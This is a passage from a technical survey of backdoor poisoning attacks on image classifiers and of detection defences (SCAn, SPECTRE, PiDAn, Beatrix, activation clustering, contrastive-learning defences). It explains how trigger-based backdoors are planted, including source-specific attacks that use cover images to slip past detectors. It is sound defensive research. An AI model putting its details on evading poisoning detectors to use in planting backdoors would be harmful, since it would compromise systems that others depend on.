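Two further results give less direct evidence about source features. In the reclassification test, the new network assigned 90% to 98% of the removed poisoned digits to their source class. Because that network had never learned the trigger, the result shows that the source content is in the image but not what the backdoored network does with it. Chen and colleagues also repaired a backdoored MNIST network by relabelling the poisoned samples with their source classes and continuing to train. This took 14 epochs (passes through the relabelled samples), compared with 80 for training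 from scratch on the full dataset, and reduced error rates from between 31% and 35% to 1.6% or less. One would expect quick repair if the network still had the source features, but starting from a trained network usually saves time anyway.

### How often the trigger is enough

Tang and colleagues started from the observation that poisoning images from a single class can create a backdoor that works on many others, which fits poorly with a large role for source features. They tested this on GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs with 43 classes. They pasted a small box on 200 training images from each chosen source class, gave those images the target label, and varied the number of source classes from one to ten. As a control, they kept one source class and raised the number of poisoned images instead. They measured how often the trained network assigned three kinds of triggered image to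 the target class: images from the source classes, images from all classes, and "trigger-only" images, made by pasting the box on random pictures that belong to no class. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Source classes | Poisoned images (share of whole training set) | Source-class images | Images from all classes | Trigger-only images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (0.5%) | 99.6% | 54.6% | 98.7% |
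| 1 | 400 (1.0%) | 99.4% | 56.7% | 99.1% |
| 1 | 1,000 (2.5%) | 99.7% | 63.2% | 100% |
| 1 | 2,000 (4.9%) | 99.6% | 67.1% | 100% |
| 2 | 400 (1.0%) | 99.4% | 69.6% | 100% |
| 5 | 1,000 (2.5%) | 99.1% | 83.1% | 100% |
| 10 | 2,000 (4.9%) | 99.4% | 95.8% | 100% |

Tang and colleagues concluded that the network recognises the trigger separately from the object in the picture. The trigger-only results support this. Every poisoned sample in the first row contained the same kind of sign, but the network's response to the box hardly depended on the sign.

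The 54.6% success rate in the same row, however, suggests that the trigger did not fully determine the representation. If it had, pasting it on a sign from another class would have worked as well as pasting it on a random picture. It failed on nearly half of those signs, so their content still affected the outcome.

The number of source classes also mattered more than the number of poisoned images. Poisoning 400 images from two classes spread the backdoor further than poisoning 2,000 images from one class. The rate for all classes rose with more source classes partly because it includes the source classes themselves. But if all 43 classes were equally common, the rate on the other classes alone would still have risen from a little over 50% with one source class to about 95% with ten. So with enough source classes, the trigger came close to overriding image content, even in classes it had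 never appeared with.

These are all measurements of labels, which leave most of the representation undetermined. The last hidden layer of this network has 512 features, and its class probabilities depend on at most 42 directions among them, so information about the original sign could remain in the other 470 even when the trigger determines the label every time. Tang and colleagues examined the representations by plotting triggered images from two source classes on two principal components. In a clean network, the two groups are easy to separate. In the backdoored network, they partly overlap, though some of the difference between them is still visible, and both stay apart from the clean images of the target class. Tang and colleagues conclude that the trigger "predominantly" affects the representation. They also found that this effect weakens when an attacker trains a source-specific backdoor,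 which works only on chosen classes.

### The pull a trigger needs

A short argument from 2022 helps to reconcile the two accounts. Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training Set Cleansing of Backdoor Poisoning by Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, consider a linear classifier that computes the score of each class k directly from the pixels, as w_k·x. The attacker takes an image x from class s, adds a trigger Δ, and labels the result t. Suppose that training fits every example with a margin of at least τ, meaning that the score of the given label exceeds every other score by τ or more. For the poisoned sample, this gives

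(w_t − w_s)·(x + Δ) ≥ τ.

Suppose also that the classifier gives the clean original its true class by the same margin:

(w_s − w_t)·x ≥ τ.

Adding the two inequalities cancels x and leaves

(w_t − w_s)·Δ ≥ 2τ.

Wang and colleagues take this to suggest, loosely, that the classifier ties the trigger to the target class more strongly than it ties ordinary features to their true class. Comparing 2τ with τ does not establish that, because both are only lower bounds. But rearranging the first inequality does:

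(w_t − w_s)·Δ ≥ τ + (w_s − w_t)·x.

The left side is the trigger's pull toward the target class, and the last term is the evidence for the source class in the image. The pull must exceed this evidence by at least τ. Since Δ is the same for every image, the pull must be large enough even for the poisoned sample with the strongest evidence for its true class.

The argument requires a linear classifier, a trigger that adds the same values to every image, and training that fits every poisoned sample. A patch that replaces pixels doesn't meet the second condition. The classifier must also label the clean originals correctly, which fitting the training data doesn't guarantee, because in this setup the attacker removes the originals from the training set. Wang and colleagues also assume that every class except the target is a source class.

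The argument for linear classifiers extends to deep ones, because their final layer is linear in the representation. The same algebra works with the clean representation h in place of x and the displacement caused by the trigger in place of Δ. This displacement can differ between images, so the argument no longer implies a single pull common to all of them. It still implies that, for each poisoned sample the network fits, the displacement outweighs the evidence for the source class in the score difference between s and t. It does not constrain directions that don't affect the scores, so the source features can remain unchanged there.

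Dropping the last assumption, that every class is a source class, may explain the traffic-sign results. Suppose the trigger has a pull of 4 toward the target against every other class. A triggered image from the source class with evidence of 3 for its own class is then classified as the target, and so is a random picture with evidence near 0 for any class. A sign from another class with evidence of 5 keeps its own label. Training requires a pull above 5 only if the poison includes images from that other class, however many come from the source class.

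Source features can therefore persist, as Chen and colleagues claim, even though the trigger usually decides the label, as Tang and colleagues claim. The source features still count against the trigger and sometimes outweigh it, but training makes the trigger's effect larger wherever the poisoned examples require it.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-World Scenarios*, found the same dependence on variety in CIFAR-10. With the number of poisoned images fixed, attack success fell as the images came from fewer classes. The drop was larger when the trigger was a faint picture blended over the whole image than when it was a small patch, although the two triggers worked about equally well when the poisoned images came from every class. The researchers attribute this to "entanglement", meaning that the network uses ordinary features and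 trigger features together to fit a poisoned sample. They expect a blended picture to be more entangled because it resembles ordinary image content more than a patch does.

Heat maps of the image regions behind a decision have supported both sides. Wang and colleagues show one for a triggered test image, and it concentrates on the trigger. Li, Sun and colleagues show several for poisoned samples with the same trigger, and they differ considerably from image to image. This evidence is limited because there are only a few images and they come from different datasets.

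Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, show how much the margin argument owes to the assumption that training fits the poisoned samples. They model two classes as Gaussian clouds, and poisoned samples as a third cloud centred on the source class's mean plus a trigger shift. A linear classifier trained by least squares on unlimited data then has an exact solution. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and in the limit of few poisoned samples and a large trigger, the attack success rate is

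Φ(−S + ((1 + 2S²)/S) · e/(e + 2)).

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, S is the distance of each class mean from the midpoint in units of the noise, and e is the poisoned share of the source class times the square of the trigger's size, with that size measured in the same units.

With S = 2, clean accuracy is 97.7%. For a trigger of size 10, the formula gives an attack success rate of about 31% when 1% of the source class is poisoned, 60% at 2% and 95% at 8%. At 1%, the classifier leaves most of the poisoned samples on the source side, so the trigger's effect is usually weaker than the source evidence. Even with unlimited e, the rate does not exceed 99.4%.

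To model a network that learns its own features, Seddik and Seddik then add a neuron that responds to the square of the input's component along one direction, and align that direction with the trigger. The ceiling stays the same, but a much weaker trigger can reach it. If the attacker poisons a hundredth as many samples, the linear classifier needs a trigger ten times as strong for the same success rate, while the model with the extra neuron needs one about 3.2 times as strong. In their experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks that learned features needed a weaker trigger than networks with frozen features at every poisoning rate. This makes the assumption of a good fit more plausible for deep networks than for the linear model in which Wang and colleagues stated it.

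### Recovering the source class from triggered inputs

If source features survive, undoing the trigger's effect inside the network should restore the original class. Li, Xiang and colleagues tested this without changing any trained weights in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023). They first estimated the trigger from the network and a small set of clean images. Then, layer by layer, they shifted and rescaled each neuron's activations so that triggered images produced the same distribution as clean ones. The correction was the same for every image, so it could not have supplied an individual image's class.

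The table gives the share of triggered CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 assigned to their true class.

| Trigger | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Small patch | 4.0% | 88.4% |
| Faint chessboard over the whole image | 2.9% | 87.9% |
| Single pixel | 10.2% | 88.6% |
| Slight warping | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| Blended picture | 2.5% | 62.5% |
| Sinusoidal stripes | 0.1% | 33.6% |

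Clean accuracy before correction was 90% to 93%, so nearly all of the class information was recoverable for the first four triggers. The results for the blended picture and the stripes may have been weaker because those triggers destroyed more of the source content, or because the estimated trigger and the neuron-by-neuron correction fitted them badly. Covering the whole image cannot be the full reason, since the chessboard and the warping also cover it.

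Li, Xiang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified two-class model, accuracy on triggered inputs rises steadily as the correction goes from none to complete. They assume that triggered inputs follow a Gaussian distribution whose mean is the source class's mean plus a shift. Because this assumption already implies that source content survives, the theorem cannot be evidence that it does.

The experiment is limited as evidence about the last hidden layer because it corrected every layer, so it may have removed the trigger's effect early and let the later layers process a nearly clean image. The subtraction experiments of Ahlers and colleagues avoid this problem because they changed one depth at a time. Subtracting one fixed vector after the final block of a CIFAR-10 network restored the true label of most triggered images for five of the seven attacks, so the representations at that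 depth must still have contained the source class of those images. The failure on the Blind attack doesn't show that the source class was lost, because one fixed vector may have been the wrong correction. At the best depth for each attack, accuracy fell at most 13.4 percentage points short of clean accuracy in any configuration.

Activation clustering can fail even when triggered inputs keep features of their source class. Wang and colleagues ran it on poisoned CIFAR-10 data, removed the flagged examples and retrained. They even gave the method the target class. The attack success rate fell from 98.4% to 3.2% for a small patch and from 99.9% to 1.7% for a small patch of blended noise. It did not fall for a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image (99.9% before, 100% after) or for warping (67.6% before, 68.9% after).

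Wang and colleagues explain that images with a local trigger contain mostly source-class features, whereas with a global trigger the network can place poisoned samples close to clean images of the target class. But the chessboard trigger changes pixels by only 3 levels out of 255, which leaves the source content almost intact. In the networks that Li, Xiang and colleagues tested, a similar chessboard left the source class almost fully recoverable. A lack of source content in the images is therefore probably not why clustering failed. Clustering with 2-means may also have split the class along some larger natural variation, in which case its failure would not show that the poisoned samples lay among the clean ones.

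Even a patch trigger does not always produce distinctive features at the end of the network. *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks by Layer-wise Feature Analysis* (2023) measures, at each layer, the angle between an image's features and the average features of clean target-class images. It assumes that the network relies mainly on class features to classify clean images and on trigger features to classify triggered ones. For BadNets on a ResNet-18, however, triggered images and clean target-class images have similar angles in the last layer of the feature extractor. Two groups can make the same angle with the average and still lie on different sides of it, so this result does not contradict the clusters that Chen and colleagues found. It does mean that closeness to the target-class average in that layer is a poor test of whether the network classified an image by its content or by its trigger.

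## 2019 to 2022: Source-specific backdoors and better statistical models

The 2018 detection methods work best when the trigger overrides everything else in an image. Tang and colleagues showed that an attacker can avoid this by making the backdoor source-specific. In their example, a face-recognition system misidentifies a corrupt system administrator as the chief executive when the administrator wears the trigger, but still recognises anyone else who wears it.

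The targeted contamination attack (TaCT) requires control of only part of the training data. The attacker adds the usual poisoned samples from the source class and also cover images, which carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels.

### Why the representation must depend on the content

A network trained without cover images can fit the poisoned samples by mapping every triggered image to one region of the last hidden layer. Cover images prevent this because they contain the trigger but keep their correct labels. If a triggered stop sign must be classified as "speed limit" and a triggered yield sign as "yield", the two cannot have the same representation, so the representation has to depend on the sign as well as the trigger.

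In the margin argument from the previous section, each poisoned sample sets a minimum for the trigger's pull toward the target class t. A cover image adds the opposite condition, a maximum. If its clean representation is h and the trigger displaces it by b, then giving it its correct label c by a margin of τ requires

(w_t − w_c)·b ≤ (w_c − w_t)·h − τ.

Ordinary poisoning sets only the minimum, which leaves the network free to learn a pull strong enough to override any content.

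A trigger can meet these conditions even if it moves every image in the same way. Suppose it lowers the "stop" score by 6 and raises the "speed limit" score by 2. A stop sign that scored 5 for "stop" and 0 for everything else now scores −1 for "stop" and 2 for "speed limit", so the network calls it a speed limit sign. A yield sign that scored 5 for "yield" and 0 for everything else keeps its label because its "speed limit" score rises only to 2. The conditions also don't determine how close triggered stop signs come to clean speed-limit signs, so whether the two groups mix has to be tested empirically.

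Tang and colleagues tested TaCT on German traffic signs, with poisoned samples from one source class making up 2% of the training set. Cover images amounting to 0.1% of the set were enough to confine the backdoor to that class. The network assigned 97.0% of triggered source images to the target class, but only 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. With 1% cover images, the figures were 98.0% and 4.7%.

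In a plot of the target class's top two principal components, TaCT's poisoned samples overlapped with the clean images, unlike those of an ordinary backdoor. Activation clustering, which splits each class with 2-means, also failed because the silhouette scores of target classes no longer stood out from those of clean classes. To catch 95% of the target classes, the method had to flag 77.5% of clean classes on the traffic signs and 21.1% on CIFAR-10. For ordinary backdoors, it caught the same share without flagging any clean classes.

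Tang and colleagues describe the two groups as almost indistinguishable, but the plot omits most directions, and their own detector found a difference.

### SCAn: one group or two

The statistical contamination analyser (SCAn) uses the other classes to learn what normal variation looks like. It treats each representation as a sum,

h = μ_k + e,

where μ_k is the identity of class k and e is variation within the class. For faces, the identity would be the person and the variation would be things like pose and expression. SCAn assumes that e follows the same Gaussian distribution in every class, with covariance S, since people smile in much the same way whoever they are. A target class then contains two identities, μ_1 for its clean images and μ_2 for its poisoned ones, with the same variation around each.

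The method has five steps:

1. Estimate S from a small set of clean images. An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between splitting each representation into identity and variation and updating the covariances of both.
2. Take all training images with one label and divide them into two groups at random.
3. Estimate the mean of each group, then reassign every image to the group whose mean is nearer. The squared distance from h to a mean m is (h − m)ᵀS⁻¹(h − m), which counts a difference more heavily in directions where clean images vary little.
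4. Repeat step 3 until the groups stop changing.
5. Compute how much better two means fit the class than one, and compare the result with the other classes.

Apart from small adjustments to the means, steps 2 to 4 are the same as running 2-means on whitened representations, so SCAn differs from activation clustering mainly in how it measures distance.

The fifth step is a likelihood-ratio test. For Gaussian groups with a common covariance, the test statistic J is the sum of squared distances to a single mean, minus the sum of squared distances to the two group means. If n images carry the label, a share ε of them are poisoned, the gap between the means is Δ, and the split is correct, then

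J = nε(1 − ε)ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ.

The factor ε(1 − ε) also appeared in the covariance of a poisoned class, but here S⁻¹ rescales the gap.

J is positive even for a clean class, because two means always fit at least as well as one. Splitting a single Gaussian cloud in half gives a J of about 0.64n. SCAn therefore measures how far each class's J lies from the median over all classes, in units of the typical deviation from that median, and flags a class if this distance exceeds e², or about 7.4.

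The formula also implies that the method should struggle when only a small share of a class is poisoned. If 5% is poisoned and the gap is six standard deviations, the correct split gives J = 1.71n, well above 0.64n. If only 1% is poisoned, the same gap gives 0.36n. Cutting through the middle of the clean images then improves the fit more than isolating the poisoned ones, so the algorithm would tend to choose the wrong split.

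Tang and colleagues trained 1,376 networks with source-specific backdoors on the traffic signs and 320 on CIFAR-10, and gave SCAn 1,000 clean test images. When set to detect 95% of target classes, SCAn wrongly flagged 0.15% of clean classes on the traffic signs and none on CIFAR-10. These results are strong evidence that TaCT leaves a difference between the representations of triggered and clean inputs that the two-component plot does not show.

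SCAn needs a small amount of trustworthy data. On the traffic signs, it still identified the target class when the clean set was 0.3% of the size of the whole dataset, and in another test it still worked when up to 17% of the "clean" images in each class were contaminated. It also needs most classes to be clean, because it compares each class with the median. With a clean set of 1%, it began to miss target classes when an attacker planted eight or more triggers, each aimed at a different class.

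### Why the direction of greatest variance can miss the poison

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the defender has no clean data. It starts from a case where the spectral-signature method of Tran and colleagues fails. Hayase, Kong and colleagues poisoned the "deer" class of CIFAR-10 with 125 pictures of trucks, each with one altered pixel. The spectral-signature method removed none of these pictures, and after retraining, the attack success rate rose from 62.7% to 83.4%, presumably because the method had deleted only clean deer images.

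An example with two features shows how this can happen. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 100 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the two features are uncorrelated. Now suppose that 5% of the samples with the target label are poisoned, and that these differ from the clean ones only by a shift of 6 along the second axis. The variance along that axis becomes

1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 6² = 2.71.

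Poisoned and clean samples hardly overlap along the second axis, where the shift is six standard deviations. But the top direction is still the first axis, which has a variance of 100, and both groups have the same distribution along it. Deleting the 7.5% of samples with the highest scores would therefore remove only about 7.5% of the poisoned ones, the same as deleting at random.

Whitening by the clean covariance divides the first feature by 10 and leaves the second unchanged. The variances become 1 and 2.71, so the direction of greatest variance is now the second axis, where the poisoned samples stand out.

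A defender who doesn't know which samples are poisoned might whiten by the covariance of the whole class instead. This divides the second feature by √2.71 ≈ 1.65, which removes the extra variance the poison added.

| Rescaling | Variance along first axis | Variance along second axis | Gap between group means |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 2.71 | 6 |
| Whitening by the clean covariance | 1 | 2.71 | 6 |
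| Whitening by the contaminated covariance | 1 | 1 | 3.64 |

In the last row every direction has the same variance, so there is no top direction. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) proves the same point, that after whitening by a non-robust covariance, principal-component analysis is equally likely to pick any direction. When there are many dimensions, that direction is almost certain to miss the poison.

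Whitening by the wrong covariance hides the groups from any method that relies on unusually large variance, but the groups remain separate. Each group's standard deviation along the second axis also shrinks, to 0.61, so the means are still six standard deviations apart.

### Estimating the clean covariance from poisoned data

SPECTRE therefore depends on estimating the clean covariance from data that include the poison. Hayase and colleagues use an existing robust estimator, which whitens the samples by their ordinary covariance and searches for a quadratic function of the features that varies more than it would if the data were Gaussian. The estimator then sets aside the samples with the most extreme values of that function and repeats these steps until it finds no such function.

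This works because a small, distant group raises the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, even when the variance looks ordinary. In the last row of the table, if each group is Gaussian, that average is 3 along the first axis and about 9 along the second. The estimator would detect the second axis and trim the samples at its far end.

The guarantee for this estimator assumes that clean data are Gaussian, and the number of samples required grows with the square of the number of features. Hayase and colleagues had 4,096 features, taken from a layer slightly before the last hidden layer, and only 5,000 clean images per class. SPECTRE therefore first projects the representations onto their top k principal directions. If k is too small, the projection may discard the direction that separates the poison, and if k is too large, it includes directions where clean data are far from Gaussian.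 No fixed k worked for every attack. With k = 20, SPECTRE removed 76.5% of poisoned samples on average but none in the worst case. Choosing k separately for each attack, by a rule that doesn't require knowing which samples are poisoned, raised the average to 98.2% and the worst case to 87.1%.

After whitening, SPECTRE gives each sample an outlier score called the quantum entropy (QUE) score. If h̃ is the whitened representation and Σ̃ the covariance of all whitened samples, including the poisoned ones, the score is

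τ = h̃ᵀQh̃ / Tr(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)).

Here I is the identity matrix, ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. The number α sets how much extra weight the score gives to directions with excess variance. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is the squared length divided by k. As α grows, the score approaches the squared projection onto the direction of largest variance.

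Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In the two-feature example, this gives the first axis a weight of 1 and the second a weight of e⁴ ≈ 54.6. A clean sample one standard deviation from the mean on both axes scores 1, and a typical poisoned sample at (0, 6) scores about 35.

They chose α = 4, a value between the extremes, because each extreme failed on some attack. With 500 samples poisoned by a single pixel, scoring by squared length left 3 poisoned samples in the data, while scoring by the top direction left 118. The poisoned samples varied widely among themselves, which tilted the top direction 36 degrees away from the line between the two means. With about 62 poisoned samples and three different pixels, scoring by the top direction left 5 and scoring by squared length left 22, since the signal was weak and confined to few directions. Scoring with α = 4 left 0 poisoned samples in the first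 attack and 5 in the second.

The next table shows the effect of whitening. All three versions use the QUE score, with k chosen separately for each attack. The target class has 5,000 clean images.

| Trigger or attack | Poisoned samples | Attack success rate before removal | Removed without whitening | Removed, ordinary covariance | Removed, robust covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 471 | 471 | 500 |
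| One pixel | 250 | 89.4% | 131 | 203 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 0 | 51 | 124 |
| Faint stripes | 500 | 97.5% | 19 | 421 | 493 |
| Faint stripes | 250 | 96.1% | 2 | 105 | 248 |
| Faint stripes | 125 | 91.2% | 0 | 67 | 124 |
| Clean-label, small perturbations | 125 | 84.3% | 1 | 125 | 125 |
| Clean-label, generated images | 125 | 68.0% | 79 | 124 | 125 |

Without whitening, the method misses almost all the poisoned samples in several attacks that succeed more than 80% of the time. The last column shows that these samples were separable from clean ones, but not along the directions of greatest variance. So when the spectral-signature method fails to detect a backdoor, that is weak evidence that the poisoned and clean samples aren't separated in the latent space.

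Whitening by the ordinary covariance does better than the two-feature example might suggest, and it works almost perfectly for the two clean-label attacks. One likely reason is that poisoned samples can still be unusually long after this whitening, even though no direction has extra variance. But because the covariance is contaminated by the poisoned samples, the gap between the means stays below 1/√(ε(1 − ε)) no matter how far those samples are shifted. That limit is about 4.6 when ε, the poisoned fraction of the class, is 5%, and ordinary variation in many other directions can hide a gap of that size. With 64 directions and the numbers from the example, the squared lengths of poisoned and clean samples differ on average by about one standard deviation after this whitening, compared with more than three after whitening by the clean covariance.

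SPECTRE also has failures that whitening does not fix. Hayase and colleagues tested nine other pairs of source and target classes. With the one-pixel trigger, SPECTRE removed at least 493 of 500 poisoned samples for every pair, and at least 118 when there were only 125. It did worse against a variant in which each poisoned sample carries one of three pixels and test images carry all three. When 125 dogs were labeled as cats, it removed only one of them, and the attack success rate after retraining was 66.8%. They suspect that the poisoned and clean representations had already merged earlier in the network, but they did not test this.

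SPECTRE was also inconsistent against backdoors in small synthetic training sets. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) reports that its success varied by dataset and that it could not separate the poison on CIFAR-10.

### PiDAn: looking where clean images vary little

*PiDAn* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) presents a method based on the idea that clean and poisoned representations lie close to different linear subspaces, such as two planes that cross. The two groups may therefore overlap in places even though they extend in different directions.

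The method scales every representation to length one, centres the features using clean test images, and stacks the results as the columns of a table X. It then takes the top k principal directions of the class as the columns of a matrix P, where k is large enough to cover 95% of the variance. Clean images usually outnumber poisoned ones and vary more, so these directions should mostly describe the clean subspace. Finally, PiDAn looks for a list of weights a, one per image, that solves

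maximise aᵀXᵀ(I − PPᵀ)Xa subject to aᵀa = 1.

The matrix I − PPᵀ removes whatever lies in the subspace of P. Clean images should have little left after this step, so the solution should give them weights near zero and poisoned images larger weights. A likelihood-ratio test checks whether one Gaussian or two fit the weights better, and 2-means clustering on the weights identifies the poisoned images.

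PiDAn is similar to the earlier methods. By standard linear algebra, the best weight for image i is proportional to u·x_i, where u is the direction of greatest variance after removing P. If P comes from the same table X, u is principal direction k + 1. PiDAn therefore discards the directions that hold most of the variance and scores images along the next one. This would explain why it can find poison that the top direction misses, as in the example with variances of 100 and 2.71.

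Wang, Li and colleagues compared three methods on TaCT, using traffic signs and 20 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph dataset. The table shows how well each method identified poisoned samples when given the target class.

| Method | ImageNet: poisoned samples flagged | ImageNet: clean samples flagged | Traffic signs: poisoned samples flagged | Traffic signs: clean samples flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
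| Activation clustering | 74.9% | 11.5% | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| SCAn | 65.1% | 34.5% | 33.4% | 52.2% |
| PiDAn | 95.2% | 3.0% | 97.5% | 13.4% |

Activation clustering did fairly well under TaCT, so 2-means can still partly separate triggered examples from clean ones. The method had more trouble identifying the target class. With a silhouette threshold of 0.12, it flagged 10% of ImageNet target classes and 21.6% of clean classes.

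SCAn identified at least 96% of the target classes in both datasets, but on the traffic signs it flagged a larger share of clean samples than of poisoned ones. It did just as badly on an ordinary BadNets backdoor, flagging 35.0% of poisoned samples and 52.1% of clean ones, although Tang and colleagues had found that SCAn could identify individual triggered signs almost perfectly. A difference in implementation therefore seems a more likely cause of these sample-level errors than mixed representations.

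The evidence that the groups are hard to separate is also weaker than it appears. A linear support-vector machine, which fits the best flat boundary between two labelled groups, classified only 68% to 77% of traffic-sign representations correctly. But PiDAn did much better without labels, and its boundary is also flat because its weights are a linear function of the scaled representations. The difference may be because the support-vector machine used only a few principal components, or because the scaling made the groups easier to separate.

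PiDAn's good results also come from heavily poisoned classes. In the ImageNet tests, a third of the images in the target class were poisoned. When there were 5% as many poisoned samples as genuine ones, the anomaly score fell below the detection threshold.

Even if the means coincide exactly, the subspace model allows poisoned samples to spread out on both sides of zero along u while clean ones stay close to zero. A mixture of a wide and a narrow Gaussian would fit such weights better than one Gaussian, so PiDAn could in principle flag the class. Picking out the poisoned samples would be harder, because 2-means separates groups by their centres and both groups would have the same one.

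### Beatrix: differences in how features vary together

In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied a backdoor that uses a different trigger for each image. The attack is training-controlled because the attacker trains a trigger generator together with the classifier. A trigger made for one image rarely works on another. In a plot of the top two principal components on CIFAR-10, poisoned and clean samples of the target class were mixed together, much as they had been under TaCT.

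SCAn performed poorly on this attack. Ma and colleagues say this is partly because it relies on the gap between the means, which its statistic J measures, and partly because it assumes that both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance. They report that about 60% of features failed a normality test. This casts doubt on the Gaussian assumption, although such a test can detect departures too small to matter.

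Their method, Beatrix, uses Gram matrices, which record how strongly pairs of channels are active together. If v is a table of activations with one row per channel and one column per position in the image, the Gram matrix is G = vvᵀ. For a representation x that is a single vector, the entry in row i and column j is x_i x_j. Averaged over a group with mean μ and covariance Σ, the matrix becomes

E[xxᵀ] = μμᵀ + Σ.

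The difference between the average Gram matrices of two groups is therefore μ_1μ_1ᵀ − μ_2μ_2ᵀ + Σ_1 − Σ_2. If the means are equal, the first two terms cancel but the difference in covariance remains.

For example, if the clean representations are (1, 1) and (3, 3) and the poisoned ones are (1, 3) and (3, 1), both groups have a mean of (2, 2), and each feature has the same variance in both. But the features rise together in the clean group and move in opposite directions in the poisoned one, so the average product of the two features is 5 for clean samples and 3 for poisoned ones.

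A backdoor could produce equal means with different covariances by moving images from every class by roughly the same vector. This shift can bring their overall mean to that of the target class while leaving the original classes spread out around it. In their subtraction experiments, Ahlers and colleagues found nearly such a common shift in the last block of a network with image-specific triggers. Ma and colleagues did not test whether this explains their results.

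Beatrix scores an image by comparing each entry of the image's Gram matrix with the same entry for clean images of the predicted class. The normal range for each entry extends ten median absolute deviations on either side of the clean images' median, and the score is the average amount by which entries fall outside their ranges. Thirty clean images per class were enough for the main experiments, and eight were enough to identify the target class in a further test.

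The table gives the F1 scores that Ma and colleagues measured for identifying target classes.

| Trigger | Dataset | Activation clustering | SCAn | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every image | Traffic signs | 92.5% | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Same for every image | CIFAR-10 | 79.1% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
| Different for each image | Traffic signs | 11.1% | 36.9% | 91.1% |
| Different for each image | CIFAR-10 | 42.1% | 47.1% | 90.9% |

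SCAn worked well here on ordinary triggers, so the implementation is unlikely to explain its drop in performance on image-specific ones. Beatrix could also tell individual triggered images from clean ones. On CIFAR-10 test images with image-specific triggers, it did so with an F1 score of 97.2%, compared with 33.0% for SCAn.

The equation for average Gram matrices doesn't fully explain these results, because Beatrix scores one image at a time. In the example above, the product of the two features is 1 or 9 for clean samples and 3 for poisoned ones. The averages differ, but 3 lies between the clean values, so a rule that flags values outside the clean range would miss the poisoned samples. A difference in covariance helps Beatrix only if it pushes individual Gram matrix entries outside their usual range.

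Beatrix may also use information that the last hidden layer no longer contains. Besides G, it uses higher-order versions, which raise every activation to the power p before multiplying and take the p-th root of each entry afterwards. When a channel has many positions, the higher orders give more weight to those where two channels are both strongly active. In a typical last hidden layer, each channel has been reduced to a single number, so the entry is (x_i^p x_j^p)^(1/p) = x_i x_j for every p (activations there are usually not negative), and the higher orders add nothing. False alarms fell as Ma and colleagues added higher orders, and levelled off at about the fourth. Some of the method's advantage therefore seems to come from where in the image the channels are active, which a pooled representation does not record.

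## 2021 to 2026: How training with or without labels changes the cluster

All the detection methods described so far look for poison in networks trained with labels. In those networks, only the false label connects a truck with one altered pixel to the deer class. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022), Huang, Li and colleagues tested what happens when a network trains without labels.

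"Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process" (2022) compares supervised training with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that uses only the images, on two poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. One version was poisoned with BadNets and the other with a clean-label attack. In t-SNE plots of the supervised networks, the poisoned samples formed their own cluster under both attacks. In the networks trained with SimCLR, they lay close to images of their true class.

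The clean-label result is weak evidence on whether SimCLR ignored the trigger, because the poisoned images already belong to the target class. The BadNets result is more informative, since those images came from other classes and stayed near them. Wang, Karami and colleagues found the same thing without relying on a plot. They trained SimCLR on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 BadNets samples (2% of the training set) and compared each image's label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours. The two disagreed for about 97% of poisoned samples and 11% of clean images, so nearly all the poisoned samples lay outside the target class.

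Huang, Li and colleagues explain that a large network has enough capacity to learn the trigger, and supervised training then draws the poisoned samples together because they share a label. SimCLR uses no labels that could draw them together, and its strong augmentations (random changes to the training images) damage the trigger.

### What the contrastive loss rewards

SimCLR is a form of contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to recognise two altered copies of the same image:

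1. Draw K images from the training set.
2. Make two random "views" of each by cropping, resizing, flipping and changing colours.
3. Turn each of the 2K views into a vector z of length one.
4. Compute a loss for each view, and adjust the encoder to reduce the average.

For view i, whose partner from the same image is p, the loss is

−log [exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{j≠i} exp(z_i·z_j/τ)].

The constant τ controls how strongly the loss depends on differences in similarity. Suppose two images give four views, and τ = 0.5. If a view has a similarity of 0.9 with its partner and 0.1 and −0.2 with the other two views, the fraction is 6.05/(6.05 + 1.22 + 0.67) = 0.76 and the loss is 0.27. If all three similarities were 0.9, the fraction would be 1/3 and the loss 1.10. The loss is therefore lower when a view is similar to its partner and different from views of other images.

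The formula also suggests when learning a trigger reduces the loss. If 1% of images carry the trigger and it remains visible in both views, detecting it rules out about 99% of the other images as possible partners. If a crop removes it from one view, an encoder that responds to it makes the partners less alike and increases the loss. Even when the trigger always stays visible in both views, the encoder still needs the rest of the image to tell poisoned images apart.

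A trigger can also fail even when cropping doesn't remove it. *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning* (2024) shows that a SimCLR encoder had trouble distinguishing images slightly warped by the WaNet trigger from ordinary augmented images. Presumably the encoder had learned to ignore such changes.

### A defence that postpones the labels

Huang, Li and colleagues turned their finding into a defence called decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD):

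1. Train the feature extractor with SimCLR on all the images, without labels.
2. Freeze it and train the final layers on all the images with their labels, including the false ones.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the images with the lowest loss, discard the other labels, and fine-tune the whole network on both halves.

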